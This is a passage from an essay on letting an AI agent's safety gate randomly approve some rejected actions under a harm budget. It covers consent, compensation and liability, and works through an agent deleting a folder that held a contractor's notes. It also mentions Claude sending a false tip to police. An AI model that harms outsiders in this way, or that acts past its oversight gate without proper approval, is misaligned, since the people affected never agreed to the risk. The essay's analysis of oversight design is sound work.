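The overseer shouldn't set the budget alone, because a manager whose team gains from a looser gate has a reason to set it too high. Manapat's imagined risk team could approve a monthly fraud loss without consulting any cardholders. Members of the public seem to want a say. In *Measuring the Acceptability of Experimental Research in Economics* (Capozza, Dur and Rey-Biel, 2026), 1,471 Americans judged who should set ethical standards for experiments. They gave participants, citizens and scientists the most legitimacy, while a separate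 group of economists favoured scientists over participants. Participants' vulnerability affected the public's ratings more than any other feature of an experiment, so a scheme that samples actions affecting patients or children will be especially hard to defend.

Users can agree only to risks to themselves. An employee can agree to risk a draft document but not a customer's reputation, and the police department that received Claude's false tip hadn't agreed to any risk. Employees may also find it hard to refuse a manager, so they should be able to opt out in a setting that the manager can't see. If many opt out, the overseer can't assume that actions that were harmless for the people who stayed in would be equally harmless for everyone else.

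The organisation should compensate people harmed by the trials without making them prove carelessness, because it deliberately accepted the risk of harming them. It saves money when the trials go well, so it can afford to pay when they don't. Paying compensation shouldn't restore the harm budget, though, because otherwise a rich company could run as many harmful trials as it could afford.

Responsibility for technical faults depends on who controls the part that failed. Matheson advises companies to establish, for each safety-critical part of a product, who can change it, who reviews its performance and who decides on repairs. If the agent's developer wrote the code for the random draw and reversed a comparison, as in Manapat's slides, the developer should reimburse the company that paid the victim. If the company chose an unsuitable action for the sample, it bears the cost itself. Either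 way, the victim should not have to work out who was at fault before being paid.

### A deleted folder

Suppose an agent is tidying a software project and proposes deleting a folder of old build files. Nobody has named the folder, so the gate rejects the deletion. The action is eligible for sampling, with a 5% chance of being selected. All eight team members have agreed to the trials, and the system keeps deleted files for 30 days. The random draw is 0.031, below the 0.05 cutoff, so the deletion goes ahead. The next build recreates every file, and at first the trial looks like a success.

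Twelve days later, a contractor can't find her test notes. She had saved them in the folder after joining the project, and she never received the notice about the trials. She spends four hours rewriting the notes before a colleague tells her that the system can restore the originals. At €50 an hour, she has lost €200.

If one unit in the harm budget is worth €20, the overseer had reserved two units, or €40, for the trial. The actual loss is ten units, more than the whole week's budget of 9.6, so the system stops all trials, and the person outside the team has to approve any restart.

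The company pays the contractor €200 and tells her that the deletion was a sampled approval. If it hadn't promised to do this, she might get nothing. The Product Liability Directive wouldn't help, because she used the notes for work. She would have to bring a negligence claim, which might succeed. Messaging everyone with access to the project would have taken two minutes, or less than €2 of somebody's time. If the overseer should have seen a one-in-20 chance that an outsider kept work in the folder, the expected loss was €10, more than the cost of the message, so not sending it was careless.

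The overseer answers for this mistake. The list of people who had agreed was wrong because the overseer had written it by hand and not updated it. The gate's prediction was right, the draw worked as intended and the agent did what its task required. Before the trials resume, the system should build the list from the project's access permissions and exclude any folder that someone outside the list can write to.

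The overseer also has to keep the outcome in the data, even though the trial should never have been eligible, because the gate blocks other folders that contain somebody's notes and this result represents 20 similar deletions. If most of the other deletions went well, the overseer could still loosen the gate for folders that only the build program has written to. That improvement would come partly from the contractor's loss. She could reasonably say that the €200 pays for her four hours but doesn't mean she consented to the company taking the risk.
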